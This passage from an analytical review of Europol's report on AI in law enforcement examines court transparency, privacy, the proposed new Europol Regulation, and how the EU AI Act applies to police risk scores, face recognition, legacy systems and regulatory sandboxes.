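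Secrecy is most serious when a case reaches court. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about screening air passengers' data, the EU's Court of Justice warned that AI could be too opaque for anyone to understand why a program had produced a match. People could then lose their right to an effective judicial remedy. Europol says that AI evidence must withstand scrutiny and respect the right to a fair trial, but it does not cite the judgment.

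Corroborating evidence solves part of this problem. If a face match leads police to a suspect and the prosecution then relies on fingerprints, the court can examine the fingerprints without understanding the face recognition software. The defence may still need to know that police used the software, how good the original image was, and which other candidates the software listed. A detective who checked only the top result may have overlooked the real offender.

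Europol asks who should be accountable when an AI tool causes an injustice: the developer, the police force or the regulator. It leaves the question open, but its advice that humans must always decide how to act on an output points to much of the answer. The force that acted should answer to the person it wronged, and can then take up any defect with the supplier. Blaming the individual officer would often be unfair, because the officer did not choose the tool and may have had no way to check it.

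### Privacy and the plan to widen Europol's powers

Europol argues that using software to sort messages, or the thousands of pictures on a seized phone, protects privacy. Officers do see less of this material, but the software still processes all of it.

Automation also removes the practical limit that officers' time puts on searches. If officers view 90% fewer pictures per phone but the force then searches ten times as many phones, officers see as many private pictures as before, but ten times as many people have had their phones searched.

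Limits on collecting and storing data therefore matter more than how many files an officer opens. Europol recommends such limits, in line with data protection laws. But in June 2026, the European Commission proposed a new Europol Regulation that would loosen some of the limits on Europol itself.

According to Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026), Europol is currently allowed to store data in its operational system only under categories such as "victim" and "suspect", and only in relation to existing investigations. The proposed law would let it process data on people with no established link to an investigation to find out whether the data are relevant. The proposal also includes a cloud infrastructure and a Police Shared Data Space, where investigators from different countries could work on the same case and use Europol's tools.

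The Commission bases its case on speed and on the fact that crime crosses borders. A phone number in a Belgian drugs file may also appear in a Spanish one, but neither team will know until someone sends and compares the data. The Commission wants to automate that exchange and "eliminate the need for manual handling of data". The European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation* (2026), a summary of the proposal, says this would give national forces a more complete picture of crime across the EU. It puts the extra EU funding at about EUR 1.05 billion, with a further EUR 590 million in costs for member states over seven years.

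Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, supports a stronger role for Europol but objects to how the proposal would strengthen it. Eunews (2026) reported in *Europol: expanded powers lead to greater risks to privacy* that he warned of "serious risks" because Europol could process data on unconnected people for a long, unspecified period. He wants tighter limits on purposes and storage, and clear criteria for when processing is necessary.

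Rights groups in the Protect Not Surveil coalition go further in EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (2026), objecting to automatic uploads from national police systems and a lower threshold for using biometric data. They also say Europol could begin sensitive processing without the EDPS's prior approval if Europol considered the matter urgent or the EDPS did not reply within two months. Some oversight would pass to Europol's own data protection officer.

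The coalition's statement that Europol could process data "indiscriminately" needs some qualification, because the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) keep the categories of people. If someone turns out to belong in a different category, Europol must delete any data that the new category does not allow. The EDPS's objection about unspecified periods is stronger, because it concerns the harder question of how long Europol may hold and search data before it has established which category, if any, a person belongs to. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026), an internal quality check, rated the draft impact assessment "positive with reservations".

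Europol's record on personal data makes the matter more sensitive. In 2022 the EDPS ordered Europol to categorise or delete large amounts of it. Within months, EU lawmakers changed the rules so that Europol could keep processing some of the data it already held. The EDPS challenged this in court and lost in November 2026. The Court of Justice held that the change did not directly affect the EDPS's legal position, so the EDPS had no right to bring the case (Alexandersson, 2026, *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*). The judges did not decide whether the change was lawful.

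That makes the wording of the new regulation especially important, because the EDPS may be unable to challenge it later. The EDPS might have a better chance of challenging provisions that reduce its own powers. Parliament and the Council must agree on the text before it becomes law, and they can still add the limits the EDPS wants.

### Recommendations without deadlines

Europol's recommendations are sensible on the whole, but they set no deadlines, targets or minimum standards. Europol recommends audits before deployment and regularly afterwards, but doesn't say who should carry them out, how often, or what result should stop a force from using a tool. A force could commission a short review from the supplier, ignore the findings and still say it had followed the advice.

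Audits for discrimination also need data that police may not hold. To compare error rates between ethnic groups, a force must know the ethnicity of the people in the test. FRA says collecting such data may be necessary, but only under strict conditions, with safeguards on access and storage. Europol accepts that using sensitive data can sometimes be justified, such as to train software to recognise minors, but does not explain how a force should organise a test by ethnicity.

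Its advice on training is similarly general. Officers should understand what a tool can do, its legal limits and its effects on society. For face recognition, a short practical test would be more informative. A force could show officers a set of correct and incorrect matches and count how many of the incorrect ones they catch. It could repeat the test each year and take people who do badly off reviewing duty.

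Europol recommends that police hold public forums, run education campaigns and set up channels for complaints. Some of this advice treats public doubt mainly as a lack of information. Europol writes that people are more likely to embrace AI when they hear about benefits "such as reduced crime rates or quicker response times", but it presents no evidence that AI has reduced crime rates. People may also understand a system and still oppose it. Consultation is more useful before the purchase, when residents can still influence whether the force buys the tool and where it may be used. The report has only one sentence on working with civil society groups, although they often find out what a system has been doing.

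The proposals for sharing tools are more concrete, partly because Europol already runs the necessary services. These include the Tool Repository and the Platform for Experts, which had more than 18,000 members from over 100 countries when the report came out. Europol also supports open-source AI, mainly because it would help smaller forces that cannot afford commercial products. Open-source AI could also reduce secrecy, since outsiders can inspect and test published code. The Tool Repository does not offer that benefit because only law enforcement agencies can use it.

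In 2025, Europol's Innovation Lab published more specific guidance on bias. *AI bias in law enforcement: A practical guide* covers how to prevent, find and reduce bias at different stages of a system's use. It is a better starting point than the 2024 report for a force planning an audit. Like the report, it is only advice, and each force still has to decide what error rate, or what gap between groups, is too high.

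## What it says the AI Act requires of police

The AI Act is binding on police forces, unlike Europol's advice. Europol's chapter on the Act correctly outlines the rules, under which a few uses of AI are illegal, others carry strict duties, and most carry almost none. But it gets several details wrong, and lawmakers have since changed the timetable.

### Risk levels and dates

The Act sorts AI into four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, which the European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists in full. High-risk systems need risk management, good data, records and human oversight. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to make clear that people are dealing with a machine. Everything else counts as minimal risk. The duties are split between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

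Europol's report gives the wrong year for the Act's publication, and the deadlines it lists are now out of date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, mainly because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready.

| Date | What applies to police |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent |
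| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox running |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk police systems, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

Under the ninth ban, authorities may still generate child abuse material to investigate crime where national law allows it. The Commission has published guidelines on the eight original bans, with examples, but only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation.

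### A burglary map and an individual risk score

Article 5 bans AI that predicts whether a person will commit an offence "based solely on" profiling or on an assessment of their personality. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from their personal data.

A burglary map like the Dutch Crime Anticipation System scores squares of the city, so the ban does not cover it. It also does not appear to be high-risk. In Europol's summary, the high-risk list for police covers biometric identification, some biometric categorisation, polygraphs, emotion recognition, tools that judge the reliability of evidence, profiling during investigations, and estimates of a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim. Europol notes that lawmakers removed crime analytics from the list before adopting the Act.

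The map is therefore almost certainly a minimal-risk system, and the Act does not require anyone to test it for feedback loops. The Law Enforcement Directive still applies if the inputs include personal data, such as suspects' addresses. A map with squares as small as a single house would be harder to classify, because each score would in effect describe the people living there.

The 2026 amendment makes it easier to test for bias. A new Article 4a lets police forces process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias when this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. It also covers minimal-risk systems, but does not require anyone to test for bias.

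Software that rates people from 1 to 100 for their likelihood of committing a violent offence has been illegal since February 2025 if it uses only age, address and family circumstances. If the prediction also depends on a witness's report of a recent threat, the police force can argue that it is not based "solely" on profiling. The main uncertainty in this ban is how much additional evidence is enough, since a force could add one token fact to an otherwise banned score. It is also unclear whether past arrests would be enough. They are facts about crime, but turning a list of them into a personal score is still profiling.

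The ban also exempts software that helps people assess someone's involvement in a criminal activity, provided the assessment is already based on objective facts directly linked to that activity. The exemption covers assessing whether a suspect took part in last week's robbery, but it does not seem to cover predicting whether he will commit one next year.

A risk score that falls outside the ban is classed as high-risk. Before using it, the force must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights, and the provider must test and document it. But the provider certifies its own compliance, because Article 43 does not require an outside body to check this category. Self-certification is a weak safeguard for such an intrusive tool. Dutch police used their own violence risk score for about eight years without evaluating whether it worked.

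### Live face recognition

Police may not use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine terrorist threat;
- finding a suspect in an offence on the Act's list that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

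*Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police illegally installing mobile face recognition cameras in a shopping mall to identify wanted people. It makes no difference that the mall is private property, because the public can walk in.

Police can use live identification for the three permitted purposes only if national law allows it. A member state can allow all three, some or none, and must send its rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them. The police force must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database. It needs authorisation from a judge or an independent authority for each use, and must notify two supervisory authorities.

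Europol gets most of this right, but it wrongly says that live identification must use "a closed dataset of legally acquired video footage". The amended law, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains no such condition. The condition would also make little sense, since a live camera films whoever walks past. The law instead limits when and where police may use live identification and whom they may look for.

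Europol also understates the rule on authorisation. It says police should "ideally" obtain authorisation before they start, but the Act requires them to do so except in a justified emergency, when they must request it within 24 hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

Europol makes a more dangerous mistake when it cites Article 46(2) as an example of an exception to the bans. That provision lets police put a high-risk system into service before they have approval in urgent cases, but it does not permit anything that Article 5 prohibits.

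### A face search from a CCTV still

The Act allows police to identify people after an event, as when a detective compares a still from a robbery recording with custody photographs the next day, but treats this as high-risk. It does not specify how many minutes or hours separate post-event from live identification. However, it counts "limited short delays" as real-time, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting briefly before they run the search.

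The detective first needs a lawful database. Custody photographs may qualify, but Article 5 bans AI systems that build face databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage. Europol misleadingly explains "untargeted" as collecting images without a specific, predefined purpose. A company that copies every face it can find online to sell searches to police has such a purpose, but its scraping is still untargeted.

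Article 26(10) requires police who search for a suspect or convicted person to request authorisation within 48 hours from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They don't need authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" from objective facts directly linked to the offence. The robbery still seems to fit this exception. If the search produces a name and the detective then wants to look for that man in a month of station recordings, she needs authorisation.

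Article 14(5) requires two competent people to separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. National law can waive this for police where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Europol compares the rule to peer review in forensic science but worries about the time and staff it would take for "rather basic investigative measures". The extra work looks modest. If a force wants to act on 2,000 matches a year and the second check takes ten minutes, it comes to about 330 hours, or roughly a fifth of one full-time job. Ten minutes could matter a great deal in a kidnapping, but that only supports a narrow waiver for emergencies.

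The force must also record the search in the police file and report on its use of the system every year. It may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the match.

Europol states that post-event systems must undergo a third-party assessment. That is true for now, but under Article 43, a provider that fully applies the EU's harmonised standards can choose to assess its own biometric system. Without such standards, or common specifications from the Commission, an outside body must assess it. For police systems, this body is the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. If the others are published before December 2027, many face recognition products may never need an external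 assessment.

### A sorter of phone images

Software that searches a seized phone for pictures of weapons is probably a minimal-risk system, because it classifies objects rather than assessing people. If a supervisor considered it a tool for evaluating evidence, and therefore high-risk, the provider could still invoke Article 6(3), which removes systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk to health, safety or rights.

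To pass the filter, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in earlier decisions, or prepare material for an assessment. Choosing photographs for a detective to look at fits the last of these. The provider must write down why the system passes and register it.

Europol describes the filter accurately and suggests that software for cross-referencing public records and case files could qualify. But software that uses those records to evaluate one person's habits or reliability is profiling that person, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Europol mentions this rule only in a footnote.

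The classification changes if the phone software does more. If it compares faces with a police database, the rules for the CCTV search probably apply. If it estimates age to find pictures of children, that is biometric categorisation. Article 5 bans sorting individuals by their bodily traits to infer their race, sexual orientation, sex life, union membership, or political, religious or philosophical views. Age is not on the list, so police may use the software, although it could still be high-risk.

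Europol writes that the ban on biometric categorisation does not apply when police use it to identify victims. Article 5 contains no such exception, but it has a broader one for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets and for categorising biometric data in law enforcement. Police could argue that this allows them to filter the pictures on a lawfully seized phone by apparent race, whether or not they are looking for a victim.

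### Tools already in use

Europol asks how police will manage the transition for "legacy systems" but does not answer. Article 111 of the Act covers most of the question. Banned systems get no transition period, so police should have switched them off by 2 February 2025. If a high-risk system is on the market before 2 December 2027, police and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to meet the new duties, or less time if its design changes significantly.

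According to the preamble to the 2026 amendment, whether the grace period covers a product depends on when the first unit of that model went on the market. A force could therefore buy a face search product in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and use it without certification until August 2030.

Article 111 refers to "operators", a term that includes deployers, so on a plain reading the grace period also postpones the 48-hour authorisation rule and the two-person check for older systems. Until it ends, the main protection would come from the Law Enforcement Directive and national law. That protection may be weak in some countries. Verfassungsblog, a legal affairs site, notes that many member states, including Italy and the Netherlands, copied the Directive's article on sensitive data into national law without adding special rules for how police use such data.

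### What compliance costs, and CC4AI

Europol expects the Act to increase police spending and staffing needs and to slow the adoption of new tools, but offers no estimates. It is most concerned about forces that develop their own software and therefore have to meet the duties of both provider and deployer.

More forces may count as providers than Europol suggests. Under Article 25, a force also becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that it bought, or gives an ordinary product a high-risk purpose. For example, a force that buys a chatbot to draft letters and then uses it to judge whether witness statements are reliable takes on the provider's duties, even if it wrote none of the code.

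Europol exaggerates when it predicts a "perpetual cycle of reviewing and modifying". Police must monitor high-risk systems continuously, but a system needs a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification, and changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial. The 2026 amendment also reduces the paperwork a little. Police forces can reuse parts of their data protection impact assessment in the fundamental rights assessment, for which the Commission's AI Office must supply a template.

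Europol offers a free compliance checker, CC4AI, that guides a force step by step through checking an existing or planned tool against the Act. Europol hopes it will stop national forces from interpreting the law in ways that make cooperation harder. The report gives no test results or user numbers for the checker.

A checker like this could be especially useful to small forces without a specialist lawyer. But it cannot replace the formal conformity assessment, and its result depends on how well the force describes its own tool. Any version based on the 2024 text also needs updating for the amendment.

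### Are the police exemptions too wide?

Europol welcomes the AI Act's exceptions for live identification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes them as narrow, but other critics think they give police too much leeway.

An investigation covered in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* found that France had led a campaign to weaken the Act's limits on police and border agencies, with support from countries including Italy, Hungary and Sweden. The article warns that the resulting exemptions could expose climate demonstrations and political protests to biometric surveillance. The Act exempts systems that authorities use exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. If police also use cameras from such a system to look for ordinary suspects, the Act applies, but outsiders may find it hard to tell whether they do.

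Verfassungsblog objects to the rule that police may use live identification only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", because the term is vague and could include people whom nobody suspects of a crime. It has to cover some people who are not suspects, such as missing children and trafficking victims. But the Act does not require suspicion for someone targeted over a terrorist threat either, so the rule's protection depends largely on how closely the judge examines the request.

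The rules on recorded images deserve more criticism than those on live cameras. CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights group, points out that police mostly use face recognition on recorded images, and argues that the risks to human rights remain significant. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member of the European Parliament, complained that the final text let police search recorded images without court approval, which she said was not part of the political deal of December 2023 (Biometric Update, *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*).

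Hahn's point holds for the most common kind of search. A detective with a CCTV still of an unknown offender does not need a judge's approval, and Article 26(10) sets no minimum seriousness for the offence, so shoplifting would be enough. Police can reasonably reply that asking a judge about every still would slow down routine investigations, and that a single search for one offender is far less intrusive than scanning a crowd. Limiting the exception to more serious offences would answer much of Hahn's objection and still let police search for a robbery suspect without a judge's approval.

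Member states can do this because the Act allows stricter national laws on both live and post-event identification. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a campaign guide, urges them to pass such laws. It also claims that post-event identification is effectively banned until a country updates its law to meet the Act's conditions. This is doubtful, because Article 5 explicitly requires a national law for live identification, but Article 26(10) has no equivalent requirement for recordings.

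### Regulatory sandboxes and Article 33a

A regulatory sandbox lets a developer train and test an AI system under a public authority's supervision before the system goes into normal use. The developer and the authority agree on a plan that sets out the aims, methods, time limit and safeguards. If the project uses personal data, the data protection authority also takes part.

Europol is enthusiastic about sandboxes and writes that police can use them to test tools "without real-world consequences". This is not always true, because a sandbox may include tests in real-world conditions. For example, a trial of face recognition in a railway station would scan real passengers, and a false match could lead officers to stop one of them. A force should decide before such a trial whether officers may act on the results.

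The European Data Protection Supervisor may set up a separate sandbox for EU agencies, including Europol, but does not have to.

Article 33a of Europol's founding regulation, added in 2022, lets the agency train algorithms on personal data in a protected environment. Europol presents it as an early version of the AI Act's sandboxes. The resemblance is only partial, because Article 33a gives Europol permission to use data, whereas a sandbox requires a plan agreed with an outside supervisor. Article 33a also applies only to Europol, so a national force that wants to train software on its own case files needs a separate legal basis.
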